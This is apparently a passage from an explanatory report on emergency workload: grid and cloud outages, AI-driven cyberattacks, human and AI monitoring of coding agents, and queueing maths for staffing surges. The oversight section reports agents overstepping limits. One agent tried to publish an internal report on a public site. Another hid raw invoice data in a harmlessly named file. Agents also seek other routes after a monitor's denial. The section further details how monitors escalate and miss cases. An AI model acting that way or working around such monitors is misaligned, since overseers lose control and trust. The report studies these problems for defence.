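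Computers find DynamoDB by looking up its name in DNS, the internet's address book. AWS has hundreds of thousands of DNS entries for the database, and software keeps them up to date. One program regularly writes a new plan for which machines should receive traffic, and three copies of a second program carry out the plans. Before starting on a plan, each copy checks that the plan is newer than the one in use.

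That night, one copy was unusually slow. Its check was out of date by the time it reached DynamoDB's main entry, so it replaced a new plan with an old one. Another copy was clearing out old plans at the same moment and deleted the one that had just gone into use, which left the entry empty. The error prevented all three copies from correcting it.

Engineers found the cause in 50 minutes. By 1:15 am they had a temporary fix, which also repaired some of the internal tools they needed for the rest of the job. They had restored all the entries by 2:25 am.

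Most of the outage came after DynamoDB recovered. AWS's server management system uses DynamoDB to check in with every physical server every few minutes, and it had lost contact with many of them during the failure. It now tried to reconnect to them all, but this took so long that the attempts expired and went back into the queue. Engineers had no established procedure for this, and tried several remedies before they limited incoming work and restarted parts of the system at 4:14 am. The system had reconnected to all the servers by 5:28.

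That recovery created a backlog in the next system, which sends new servers their network settings. A third system tested new servers before those settings had arrived, wrongly marked healthy equipment as faulty and took it out of service. AWS noticed this at 6:52 am. At 9:36 engineers turned off the automatic removal, which brought the healthy equipment back.

This is the kind of escalation Woods and Patterson described, and automation responding to the fault created some of the work. Automatically removing equipment would have been useful if the equipment had really been broken. Instead, it gave engineers another problem to solve while they were still dealing with the backlog.

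Even so, the outage doesn't show that AWS would be better off with less automation, because nobody could keep hundreds of thousands of address entries up to date by hand. It would be fairer to compare this system with automation that stops and alerts an operator before removing an unusual amount of equipment. AWS has since announced a limit on how much capacity the system can remove.

### Why AI might help most in an emergency

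Supporters of AI can cite both cases as arguments for using more of it. FirstEnergy's control system was still collecting the right data, and the phone calls contained strong clues. An AI that compared the calls with the data might have detected at 2:32 pm that the alarms had stopped working, 70 minutes before anyone in the control room noticed.

AI can also read far more than people can. Conklin and colleagues cite a 2023 report by Vectra AI, a company that sells AI security tools, in which security teams received an average of 4,484 alerts a day. The teams could not deal with 67% of them and said 83% were false alarms. On these figures, a team that ignored alerts at random would miss about 510 of the roughly 760 real ones each day.

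Suppose an AI filter removes 90% of the false alarms but also, by mistake, 2% of the real alerts. That leaves about 1,120 alerts, fewer than the roughly 1,480 the team can already handle, so the team would miss about 15 real alerts a day instead of 510. Analysts do not ignore alerts at random, so the actual gain would be smaller, but a filter could make many mistakes and still be a large improvement.

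AI capacity is also easier to expand. Training a control-room operator takes months or years, whereas a company can start another copy of an AI system in minutes if it has the computers. An AI does not get tired in the tenth hour of an outage, and it could investigate twenty possible causes at once while the operator keeps the system running.

Today's AI also avoids some of the faults of the expert systems of the 1980s. An operator can ask it for a one-sentence answer and ask for the details later, or object to its reasoning partway through.

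An AI system could take on more of the work as people get busier. In the design by Conklin and colleagues, a computer estimates how busy a submarine's crew are from data such as the number of nearby vessels and recent manoeuvres. When the crew are busy, the AI deals with more of the minor security alerts itself and, for serious ones, highlights a single step of its reasoning. The crew would see fewer alerts in a crisis, which is the opposite of clumsy automation. The researchers have not tested whether these data predict how well people review alerts, and they warn that crews might start approving the AI's decisions without thinking.

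There is a strong case that AI should reduce the peak in workload if it works during the emergency, correctly identifies what has gone wrong and gives answers that people can check quickly. All three conditions are less certain in an emergency than on an ordinary day.

### Whether the AI would still be running

During the AWS outage, servers that were already running stayed healthy, so an AI on those servers might have kept working if it did not depend on DynamoDB. Starting more copies would have been much harder, because attempts to launch new servers in the region often failed until mid-morning and AWS limited requests while it recovered. A company that planned to expand its AI in an emergency could therefore have been unable to do so because of the emergency itself.

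Customers also had trouble getting human help, because they could not open or update support cases for almost three hours. The support system had moved to another region as planned, but another program sent it invalid account information, which caused it to lock out legitimate users. At companies that use AWS to run their own call centres, callers heard busy tones and some staff could not sign in.

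A company can reduce this risk by keeping a second AI in another region or with another provider, but the two could still fail together if they rely on the same model or data. FirstEnergy's backup server failed because it inherited the stalled software from the primary server.

Even a provider that stays online may run short of capacity. If a storm or a software flaw affects thousands of its customers, many of them will want more AI at the same time. This is the same kind of shared-cause surge that overloads human staff, except that the shortage is of computers. The provider can probably add computers faster than it could train staff, but its promise of extra capacity is less reliable if it has promised the same to every customer.

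Submarines are an extreme example because a crew that is deep or must avoid transmitting cannot refer a suspicious alert to experts on shore. Conklin and colleagues argue that the crew may also be busiest at these times. Control rooms on land usually have better connections, but a network fault could also leave their operators without outside help when they are busiest.

### Faults that nobody has seen before

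FirstEnergy's alarm software had failed before, but not in this way, and its computer staff did not recognise the problem or know how to fix it. AWS had no procedure for reconnecting all its servers at once. An AI that relied mainly on past incidents would have had little relevant information in either case.

Besides drawing on past incidents, a capable model could reason from the system's design, as AWS's engineers presumably did, and might do it faster. It could also have run tests in a copy of the system before anyone touched the real one. AI may therefore be able to solve some new problems, but good results on familiar faults do not show how well it would handle new ones.

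Bad information may be a greater danger than a new kind of fault. In 2003, the regional coordinator used a program that predicted which lines would overload if another line failed. Its data did not show that one of FirstEnergy's lines was already out, so it missed the coming overload. An AI that relied on this program would probably have made the same mistake, and a well-written explanation could have made it more convincing. Independent measurements from the line would have helped more than better reasoning.

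AWS's equipment tests also show why permission to act matters. The automation removed healthy equipment because it relied on an ordinary test that became misleading while network settings were arriving late. An AI might have noticed the problem, but if it had not, and had been free to make repairs, it could have made the same mistake. Companies can limit the damage by letting AI make only small, easily reversed changes, though some emergencies need larger ones.

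### Whether checking is faster than doing the work

If operators check the AI's advice before they act on it, the AI saves them time on average only if it is right often enough:

Accuracy needed > time to get and check the answer ÷ time to do the work without AI

The rule assumes that a check always catches a wrong answer and that the operator then has to start over. The table applies it to a diagnosis that takes 50 minutes by hand, as the first one did at AWS. The 80% accuracy and the checking times are invented.

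| Time to get and check the answer | Accuracy needed to save time | Average time if the AI is right 80% of the time | Time when the AI is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | More than 20% | 20 minutes | 60 minutes |
| 25 minutes | More than 50% | 35 minutes | 75 minutes |
| 40 minutes | More than 80% | 50 minutes | 90 minutes |

Even an AI that is usually wrong can save time if its answers are quick to check, but a fairly accurate one saves nothing if checking takes almost as long as the work itself. A wrong answer always makes the diagnosis slower than it would have been without AI, which matters most in emergencies. If wrong answers are concentrated in the strangest and most serious incidents, the AI could make the worst incidents longer even if it shortens the average one.

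Checking a diagnosis is often much faster than making one. An engineer told that DynamoDB's address entry is empty can check this in seconds. The explanation that the network is overloaded because too many servers are reconnecting takes longer to confirm, and the obvious remedy could make things worse. AI tools would save more time if they pointed to the reading that would confirm or refute each diagnosis.

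Tests on recorded incidents can measure how often an AI finds the right cause, but researchers have to observe people at work to learn how long a worried operator spends checking its answer. Conklin and colleagues know of only one study, published by Singh and others in 2025, that followed analysts using language models in a working security centre over time. The analysts used the models to make sense of what they were seeing and to gather background, but generally not to reach the final verdict. Singh and others recommended that AI tools present evidence instead of telling analysts what to do.

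These analysts evidently found the models useful, but they still made the decision themselves and needed time to reach it. Explanations can also add to the work. *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (Ahmed, Anni and Rony, 2026) reviews research from several fields in which detailed explanations tired people out and made them more likely to accept the AI's answer without thinking. People who review the actions of AI agents face the same problem.

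Power-grid and plant operators may behave differently from security analysts, who can often spend an hour on an alert. Jamieson and Skraaning's experiment on nuclear crews cannot show whether they do, because the computer did not offer diagnoses. A better test would give similar crews the same unfamiliar fault, with and without an AI assistant, and measure how long they take to diagnose it and to check the diagnosis. In some runs the assistant should be wrong, and in others it should stop working halfway through.

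### The cyberattacks of autumn 2026

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has reported "a marked rise" in AI-driven attacks since September 2026 (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). Attackers caused this rise, so it is evidence of growing demand on defenders' time, not of harm from automated monitoring.

Japan's figures are unusually detailed because companies must report many personal data breaches within three to five days of discovering them. The table uses counts from the Personal Information Protection Commission's *最近の不正アクセスによる個人データの漏えい等の傾向*, a release by Japan's privacy regulator on breaches through unauthorised access.

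| Month in 2026 | Reports | Reports per day | Share in which the number of people affected was unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | 166 | 5.5 | 3% |
| May | 163 | 5.3 | 7% |
| June | 185 | 6.2 | 8% |
| July | 212 | 6.8 | 5% |
| August | 235 | 7.6 | 6% |
| September | 303 | 10.1 | 19% |
| 1–16 October | 830 | 51.9 | 24% |

The daily rate in early October was five times September's. The regulator's release does not mention AI, but *Double Trouble* (2026), a Nippon.com article, says AI tools are thought to have helped in many of the breaches.

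The number of attacks probably rose less than the number of reports. When one company handles data for another, both may report the same breach, so an attack on a shared service can produce many reports. *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026) describes an attack on one online service on 13 November that led to breaches affecting about 2,200 companies. The reports are still a useful guide to workload, because each affected company has to find out what it has lost and whom to tell.

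The last column of the table may be a sign of strain. In April, companies' first reports of a breach almost always included a figure for how many people it affected. By October, nearly a quarter did not. Investigators may have been too busy to find out in time, but the attacks may also have become harder to assess.

Outside help was running short too. Palo Alto Networks, a large security company, told Axios that some investigations one consultant could once handle now needed teams of five to 20 (Sabin, 2026, *The humans burning out on AI's cyber frontlines*). Demand for its response team had risen by a double-digit percentage in six weeks, and its subcontractors were at full capacity. If cases rise by 20% and each needs five people instead of one, the company needs six times as many staff. Growth in the work per case can therefore increase staffing needs much more than growth in the number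 of cases.

*Cyberattack responders are booked up as agentic AI attacks surge* (Hogg, 2026) describes a man taking calls from companies under attack who found, by mid-November, that the response firms he tried were full. *Security companies are turning away would-be clients because they lack the capacity* (Kobie, 2026) reports that some firms were refusing new clients, though not every firm agreed there was a shortage. A company that expects to hire help in an emergency may be competing with every other victim of the same attack.

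These attacks should have been a good opportunity for defensive AI. The surge was large but not very unusual, since the NCSC said that none of the weaknesses involved were new. Security firms were using AI to find weaknesses and speed up investigations. Yet one team that Sabin interviewed spent days sorting through hundreds of supposed methods of attack, many of which did not work. This work was mostly checking, and AI might eventually do much of it. We don't know how much worse the autumn would have been without the defenders' AI.

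Part of the difficulty is that defenders need permission to act. An attacker's AI can try a thousand break-ins, and it hardly matters if 999 fail. But if a defender's AI wrongly shuts down a hospital's computers, it does real harm, so someone has to authorise the action. The NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* makes the related argument that defenders cannot use AI in the same way as attackers but can do a lot to make it more useful. More AI would not help a team whose main delay is waiting for a manager's approval.

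AI could also reduce the number of emergencies by finding weaknesses before attackers do. The head of the NCSC said that AI was helping companies find and fix flaws faster than ever, and that the project behind Linux, a widely used operating system, had fixed more than a thousand in a month (Martin, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, 2026). Organisations still have to install these fixes, and some will need to test them first, so better defence may for a while give the same overstretched teams even more to do.

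## People who oversee AI agents and AI monitors

People who work with AI agents also have to decide which actions to authorise, though these are usually much less serious than shutting down a hospital's computers. An agent that writes software may ask to install a program, delete a folder or send a file to another computer. A growing number of companies leave most of these decisions to an AI monitor, which screens the agent's actions and refers only some to people. The monitor spares people a tedious job on ordinary days, but it may hand work back to them when something has gone wrong.

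### What reaches a person

Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic, has a manual mode in which it asks the user before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. In auto mode, a second AI model acts as a monitor and reviews the actions instead, as Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* explains.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the screening in more detail. The agent can read files and edit those in its own project without a check. The monitor checks most other actions quickly, then uses more reasoning to recheck any that it would block. If it still blocks the action, the agent is told and looks for a safer way to do the task. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, the user decides instead.

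Overseers may have to deal with approval requests, flagged cases and incidents. An agent that requests approval for an action has to wait until someone answers. When the monitor flags a case as suspicious, a reviewer has to decide whether it matters. After an incident, someone has to work out what the agent did and repair the damage.

The best timing data are for approval requests. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each. Each volunteer used one of four displays, and half of the requests broke the user's instructions. Some violations were hard to see. In one, the user allowed an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent asked to send the auditor a file with an ordinary name, which it had earlier filled with raw invoice data.

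| What the display showed | Median time per decision | Forbidden requests approved | Workload score (NASA-TLX) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 16.3 seconds | 55.0% | 27.3 |
| The exact details of the action | 23.4 seconds | 43.3% | 31.6 |
| The details, the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 38.6 seconds | 32.5% | 44.3 |
| The same facts, arranged to show what the action would lead to | 33.2 seconds | 24.2% | 43.0 |

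People made better decisions when they had more evidence, but they took about twice as long and found the work more demanding. The difference in approvals between the last two displays could be due to chance.

There are no comparable timings for flagged cases. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that OpenAI monitored tens of millions of its own coding sessions over five months. About 1,000 of them raised moderate-severity alerts, which went to staff for review, and many of those came from deliberate tests. That is about seven a day, which would fill only one person's working day even if each took an hour to review.

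People who oversee AI agents may have a lot to read during an incident. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) cites a study in which five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages to answer one question about the birthplaces of US presidents. Although nothing had gone wrong, the log was 7,230 words long, which would take about half an hour to read at 240 words a minute.

### When flags rise together

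In this invented example, a company's agents take a million actions a day. A fault makes the monitor flag more of them, and each flag takes longer to review.

| | Ordinary day | Day of the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Share flagged | 0.1% | 2% |
| Flagged cases | 1,000 | 20,000 |
| Time per review | 3 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Total reviewing time | 50 hours | 2,000 hours |

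The monitor still lets 98% of actions through, but the reviewers have 40 times as much work. They get 20 times as many cases, and each takes twice as long because they recognise the usual false alarms at a glance but have to investigate new kinds of false alarm.

If the company has only its usual 50 hours of reviewing time, the reviewers can spend nine seconds on each case. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, volunteers using the shortest display took a median of 16 seconds and approved more than half of the forbidden requests. Overloaded reviewers might therefore keep up with the queue by approving almost everything, and their manager would see no backlog.

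Several kinds of fault could raise many flags at once, such as a bad update to the model behind the agents. If a new version starts deleting temporary files that the old one left alone, every agent that uses it may trigger the same flag on the same morning. An update that makes the monitor stricter would have a similar effect.

Using one model as both agent and monitor makes such a fault harder to diagnose. Updating the model changes both at once, so reviewers cannot easily tell whether the agents have become worse or the monitor stricter. Both may also fail to recognize the same mistakes, so the number of flags stays low while mistakes increase. Anthropic uses a Claude model to monitor a Claude agent. It hides the agent's explanations from the monitor so that the agent cannot persuade it to approve something, but this would not help if both models misjudged the same action.

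An outage at the AI provider could also affect every agent that relies on the monitor. Anthropic documents error messages for when the monitor is unavailable and auto mode blocks an action because it cannot determine whether the action is safe. This is cautious, but many agents may get stuck at once, and users who want to continue have to check the actions themselves.

A change in a company's data can sometimes be enough to cause false alarms. By default, Anthropic's monitor treats only the code repository in which the agent is working as trusted, but companies can add their own servers to the trusted list. If a company moves its files to a new server and forgets to update the list, the monitor may flag ordinary uploads as leaks.

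Denying an agent's request can add to the surge. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which draws on interviews and a survey of software practitioners, notes that agents look for another route after a denial. If the monitor flags the new route too, one blocked task produces several cases for people to review.

The rule that sends a decision to the user after three refusals in a row could have a similar effect. In Anthropic's test on 10,000 real actions, the monitor wrongly blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. If these mistakes were independent, the chance of three in a row would be about one in 16 million. If a fault made the monitor block half of all harmless actions, the chance would be one in eight. Real mistakes are not independent, because an agent often retries something similar, so three in a row must be more common on ordinary days than one in 16 million. Even so, the rule keeps most false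 alarms from reaching people until the monitor has a serious fault, and then it passes on a great many.

Asking a person when the agent and the monitor keep disagreeing is sensible, but it fits the definition of clumsy automation. The effect depends on who gets the requests. Claude Code sends them to the user of each session, so a surge is spread over many people. A central team that reviews flags for a whole company would get all of them.

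There seems to be no public account of a faulty update or a change in data overwhelming human reviewers in this way. The example shows how quickly the work could grow, but not how likely such a fault is.

### A monitor that misses things

A monitor can also fail silently, as FirstEnergy's alarm software did in 2003. Reviewers then have less to do than usual at first, but later have to clean up the problems the monitor missed.

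Even a working monitor misses some dangerous actions. Anthropic tested its monitor on 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, and the monitor missed 17% of them. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the monitor had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. For example, a user who asks an agent to clean up some code has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the code's history.

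Suppose a company's agents attempt 100 harmful actions a day, and its monitor normally catches 83 of them. If the monitor stops working for five days before anyone notices, 415 more harmful actions get through. Had the monitor flagged them, reviewing them at three minutes each would have taken about 21 hours. If tracing and repairing the damage takes two hours per action, the clean-up takes 830 hours, and staff face all of it at once when someone discovers the fault.

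The company could discover a monitor's failure sooner by planting known errors. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) recommend this in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, mainly as a test of human reviewers and agents, but it would work for monitors too. A monitor that misses several planted errors in an hour has probably failed, even if the queue is quiet.

### How carefully people check

The monitor often replaces a human check that was already weak. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests. Most of these requests are probably harmless, so Anthropic ran an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each received one clearly dangerous command among the ordinary requests. Only 13.6% of the testers caught it. The rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or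 more requests. The monitor blocked 89% of the same commands.

People may do better in real work, since Anthropic sells the product and the testers were not protecting their own code. But the gap is very large, which suggests that sending decisions back to users during a fault provides little protection if they have to answer many requests.

Some users stop checking altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of 290 reports about agents and files. In 80, users had let the agent act without asking. Approving each action instead could mean hundreds of requests in one session. The practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* also said they gave up on reviews because of time pressure, fatigue or too much information.

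*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) found a slower change in real work. It followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code by AI agents on GitHub, a site for sharing software. Between the earlier and later part of each person's record, the share of reviews that ended in approval rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. The average number of comments per review fell from 1.01 in the first tenth of their reviews to 0.79 in the last tenth. The median time between the submission of code and its review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours.

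Yu and colleagues think the most likely explanation is habit combined with a growing backlog. Approval of human-written code fell over the same period, so reviewers were not simply becoming more lenient. But the researchers had no measure of the quality of the agents' code, and if that quality improved, more approvals and fewer comments would be reasonable. They also found no clear link between how long a review was delayed and whether it ended in approval, which is some evidence against the backlog explanation.

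Researchers can avoid the question of quality in laboratory experiments by planting errors. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, asked 36 people to complete six short programming tasks with an AI agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks and obviously wrong in two, where it failed the automatic tests. In the other two, it passed the tests but contained a silent defect. One program was supposed to subtract refunds from a customer's bill but ignored them. A participant could expose this by entering a charge and an equal refund and checking whether the total was zero.

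Participants fixed 27.8% of the silent defects in the first round of three tasks and 51.4% in the second, after seeing their results from the first. They nearly always made some check beyond the compulsory one, but many checks, such as rerunning the task's example or asking the agent to review its own code, could not have revealed the defect. In 79% of the tasks where they missed the defect and rated their confidence, they rated it 4 or 5 out of 5.

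Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on a task when they fixed the silent defect and 5.8 minutes when they did not. Part of the extra time must have gone into the repair, so five more minutes of checking would not necessarily have caught the defects left unfixed. Still, given these times, the three minutes per review in the invented example may be optimistic for code.

An obvious failure seemed to make people more careful, though not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after an obvious one, but 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, so the difference is no more than suggestive. If it is real, reviewers may be most alert just after a fault appears and relax after a few good results, even if the fault is still there.

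People may also misunderstand what a reviewer should do. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, held four workshops with 12 people who had marked students' work in psychology or computer science. Each had 20 minutes to check an AI's marks on 82 answers, or under 15 seconds per answer. Most began by re-marking every answer themselves but soon found this inefficient, and several felt frustrated, stressed or useless.

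In hindsight, the participants preferred to check only some answers, such as those with zero or full marks, or those where a few more points would save a student from failing. Several groups designed screens that sorted the answers this way. A team with 20,000 flags would need to sort them similarly, because reviewing each case from scratch takes up the time the AI was supposed to save. Faas and colleagues used the workshops to gather design ideas and did not test whether the new screens led people to catch more errors.

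People who sort an agent's work by its results can miss errors in how the agent reached them. Passi and Singh did fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that was testing AI agents. One agent had to calculate the average speed of a group of fruit flies with a light on and off. Its answer was within the accepted range, but a researcher who examined its steps found that it had used one fly to represent the whole group, and that fly's speed happened to be close to the average. Finding such an error takes expertise and time, and Passi and Singh want employers to provide both instead of adding oversight to a full workload.

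No published study seems to have measured how much work people had to do during a large failure of AI agents. Hossain and colleagues measured workload, but only for one request at a time. Dissanayake and colleagues collected NASA-TLX workload ratings after each task, but each participant supervised one agent with no queue of other cases. Yu and colleagues observed real reviewers over months but didn't measure how busy they were. A company could record flags per hour and minutes per review during a real fault, and use planted errors to find out how many errors its reviewers missed.

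### Whether oversight degrades the overseer

Mitchell and colleagues argue that the problem gets worse with time because "oversight degrades the overseer". Their argument rests partly on research about older automation.

| Step in the argument | Main support |
|---|---|
| Agents can do costly or irreversible things that tests and final checks miss, so people have to supervise them as they work | Research and incidents involving recent AI |
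| This is demanding, because people have to follow a fast stream of actions while using the agent for their own work | Studies of AI users, with older research on attention and bias |
| People who rely on automation lose awareness and skill | Bainbridge and out-of-the-loop research, with newer studies of people who use AI |
| Supervision depends on the same awareness and skill | Mostly Bainbridge and out-of-the-loop research |
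| If developers train agents on users' approval, careless approvals teach the agents to produce work that is easy to approve | A prediction based partly on research into AI that flatters its users |

For AI agents, the least certain step in the argument is that people who use automation lose the ability to supervise it. Bainbridge's plant operators lost the skill of controlling a process by hand because they no longer did it. Someone who reviews code carefully still practises finding faults in it, though perhaps not writing it. Many of the newer studies concern people who let AI do a task for them, such as writing an essay, and who were not necessarily supervising anything.

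Evidence about reviewers is mixed. The testers caught fewer dangerous commands after 50 requests, which fits the argument, but they may only have been tired or bored, which a break could fix. The participants in the programming experiment caught more defects in the second round, possibly because they had seen their mistakes. Those with more experience of AI agents did no worse than the others, although a group of 36 is too small to rule out a modest effect. So far, there is better evidence that people stop paying attention than that they lose the ability to review.

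Mitchell and colleagues also respond to objections. One is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine only returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise, and that agents may be changing too fast for people to adapt. Another is that better tools will solve the problem. They agree that tools can help, but argue that a clearer screen will not make up for a reviewer who is exhausted or doesn't understand the task. The success of Anthropic's monitor suggests that tools can remove much of the routine work, but it doesn't show that the remaining reviewers would be ready for a surge.

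### Pausing, undoing and postponing

The comparison with cockpits and power plants may also be too pessimistic. A company can often pause an agent that is writing code, while a pilot cannot stop an aircraft in mid-air to read a manual. The agent's actions are usually logged, and the company can undo many of them and wait until the next day to review them.

Pausing the agents could greatly reduce the review work caused by the invented fault. If 20,000 flags arrive evenly over 24 hours and the company pauses its agents after one hour, it has about 830 flags to review, which would take 83 hours. Many of these probably have the same cause, so reviewing a sample of 50, which would take five hours, might be enough to identify the fault and deal with most of the rest together.

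Some actions are also easy to undo. Programmers, for example, use version control, which keeps earlier versions of their files. Anthropic lets its agent edit project files without a check partly because people can review those changes later.

Other actions cannot be undone. Anthropic describes an agent that failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public website instead. The monitor blocked this, but if it had not, anyone who read the report would still have known its contents after the page was deleted. Payments and emails are also hard to take back. Some actions can be reversed, but only with a lot of work. If an agent puts wrong figures into a database and ten teams use them for three days, restoring the database does not correct the teams' work.

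Pausing can do harm when other people depend on the agent. Waymo's cars could stop safely while they waited for an answer, but some blocked traffic and emergency crews. An agent that answers customers or repairs a network may cause similar problems when it pauses, especially if it stops halfway through a change. Companies are likely to want such agents most during an emergency.

Someone also has to know that a pause is needed. Passi and Singh argue that a pause button is little use to a person who cannot tell what the agent has done. Their laboratory had to watch for mistakes that misaligned data from two sources by a single video frame. The program still ran without errors and the graph looked plausible, so nobody would have had an obvious reason to stop the agent. A complete log would contain the mistake, but finding it would take time and knowledge.

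Postponing reviews works only if the agents wait or their mistakes stay contained. If the agents carry on, later work may build on an error nobody has reviewed yet, but waiting delays the results for the people who need them.

Given these differences, reviewers could sort flagged cases by whether the action can be undone. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that permission requests could show users this information. If 95% of the 20,000 flagged actions were reversible, reviewers could start with the other 1,000, which would take 100 hours instead of the 2,000 needed for all of them. The company would still need 50 more hours than on an ordinary day, and it would need a reliable way to tell which actions were reversible. If it left that judgement to the faulty monitor, some of the most urgent cases could be reviewed last.

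## Calculating how many people a surge needs

To plan a shift, a manager needs to know the total hours of work, such as the 2,000 hours of reviewing in the last example, and also how many people must be on duty at once to keep requests from waiting too long. Call centres have worked on this problem for decades, and researchers now apply their methods to people who help automated vehicles and AI agents.

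At a hypothetical company, staff answer requests from automated machines day and night. In an ordinary hour, the machines send 60 requests, and each takes one person two minutes to answer.

### Offered load and the chance of waiting

The calculation starts with the offered load, which is the average number of people the work keeps busy:

Offered load = requests per hour × average handling time in hours

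Sixty requests an hour at two minutes each create 60 × 2/60 = 2 hours of work every hour, so two people could just keep up if a request arrived exactly once a minute. Real requests arrive irregularly, and staff cannot use a quiet period to work on requests that have not arrived yet. With only two people on duty, the queue would tend to keep growing.

In 1917 the Danish mathematician A. K. Erlang published a formula for the chance that a new request has to wait because everyone is busy. Gans, Koole and Mandelbaum (2003), in *Telephone Call Centers*, describe this formula, now called Erlang C, as the basis of the model that call centres use most. It needs three numbers:

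- A is the offered load.
- N is the number of staff on duty, which must be greater than A.
- h is the average handling time.

The chance of waiting, C, comes from two sums. X is the total weight of the situations in which everyone is busy, and Y is the total weight of those in which at least one person is free. N! means N × (N − 1) × … × 1.

X = (Aᴺ ÷ N!) × N ÷ (N − A)

Y = 1 + A + A²/2! + … + Aᴺ⁻¹/(N − 1)!

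C = X ÷ (X + Y)

Average wait = C × h ÷ (N − A)

With four staff and a load of 2, X is 1.33 and Y is 6.33, so about 17% of requests have to wait. The average wait across all requests is 0.174 × 120 seconds ÷ 2, or about 10 seconds. The requests that have to wait do so for a minute on average. With three staff, the average across all requests would be 53 seconds.

The formula assumes that requests arrive at random and independently of one another, at a steady average rate. It also assumes that handling times vary at random, with many short ones and a few long ones, that staff answer requests in order, and that nobody gives up or asks twice. Finally, it assumes that the queue has settled into its long-run pattern. Real call centres break most of these assumptions. *Does the Erlang C model fit in real call centers?*, by Robbins, Medeiros and Harrison, compares the formula with a simulation that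 relaxes many of these assumptions and finds that the formula's predictions can be significantly wrong.

### Staffing for the surge

Suppose a fault raises the number of requests to 300 an hour. The offered load becomes 10, or 20 if the requests are also harder and take four minutes each. The table shows how many staff would keep the average wait close to the usual 10 seconds.

| | Requests per hour | Minutes per request | Offered load | Staff needed | Share of time busy | Average wait |
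|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary hour | 60 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 50% | 10 seconds |
| Surge | 300 | 2 | 10 | 13 | 77% | 11 seconds |
| Surge of harder requests | 300 | 4 | 20 | 25 | 80% | 10 seconds |

The load in the last row is ten times the ordinary load, but the company needs only about six times as many staff. Larger teams are more efficient because their members are less likely to all be busy at once. The company still has to find 21 more people than usual.

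A plan based on yearly averages would not reveal this need. A six-hour surge once a year adds 1,440 requests to the usual 525,600, an increase of about 0.3%. The average rises from 60 requests an hour to 60.2, and the formula still gives a staff of four.

### When demand exceeds capacity

If the company keeps four staff on duty during the surge, Erlang C gives a meaningless answer, because the load of 10 is greater than the number of staff and N − A is negative. The queue keeps growing for as long as the surge lasts, so it has no long-run average length.

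A simpler calculation works better here:

Backlog = (requests per hour − requests the staff can clear per hour) × hours

Wait for a new request = backlog ÷ requests the staff can clear per hour

Four people clear 120 requests an hour, so the backlog grows by 180 an hour. After one hour, 180 requests are waiting and a new one will wait about 90 minutes. If each request takes four minutes, the staff clear only 60 an hour, so after an hour 240 are waiting and a new one will wait four hours.

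The backlog calculation ignores chance variation. This hardly matters when demand is far above capacity, but it makes the calculation misleading when the two are close. With 11 staff and a load of 10, the calculation predicts no backlog, but according to Erlang C the average wait would eventually reach 82 seconds.

If each request takes two minutes and there are four staff, 1,080 requests are waiting when the six-hour surge ends. The staff can then clear only 60 more per hour than arrive, so they need another 18 hours to catch up. Over those 24 hours, 2,880 requests wait an average of four and a half hours each. The surge barely changes the number of requests in the year, but these requests wait about 13,000 hours in total, compared with about 1,500 hours for all the others.

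The acceptable wait depends on what happens in the meantime. *SARC* (2026), a proposed framework for controlling AI agents, applies Erlang C to agents' requests to people and compares the wait with the time in which an action can still be undone. In one of its examples, an agent needs a manager's approval to place an order worth €50,000 or more, and the system refuses the order if nobody answers within ten minutes.

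In the invented company, requests that arrive more than about seven minutes into the surge would wait over ten minutes, so with the same limit, the system would start refusing requests after about 17 minutes. The backlog would then stop growing, because refused requests would leave the queue. But the four staff could still answer only 120 of every 300 requests, so the system would refuse the other 60%. Refusing them is safer than approving them automatically, though it could stop a lot of legitimate work.

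### Late staff, repeat requests and fatigue

Extra staff rarely arrive the moment a surge begins. Someone has to notice the surge and call them in, and they need time to get to work. The next table shows what happens if nine more people join the original four, depending on when they arrive during the six-hour surge. Each request takes two minutes.

| Extra staff start work | Largest backlog | Backlog cleared | Total waiting, all requests |
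|---|---|---|---|
| At once | Very small | – | 6 hours |
| After 1 hour | 180 | 3 hours after the start | 270 hours |
| After 2 hours | 360 | 6 hours after the start | 1,080 hours |
| Never | 1,080 | 24 hours after the start | 12,960 hours |

Even staff who arrive two hours late prevent more than 90% of the waiting. If they arrived one hour late instead of two, the remaining waiting would fall by three quarters, because the backlog would be half as large and last half as long.

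Thirteen people can keep up with the surge, but they would need four hours to clear a backlog of 360 requests, because they handle 390 an hour while 300 more arrive. Clearing it in one hour would take 22 people. A company that expects its extra staff to arrive late therefore needs more of them than Erlang C suggests.

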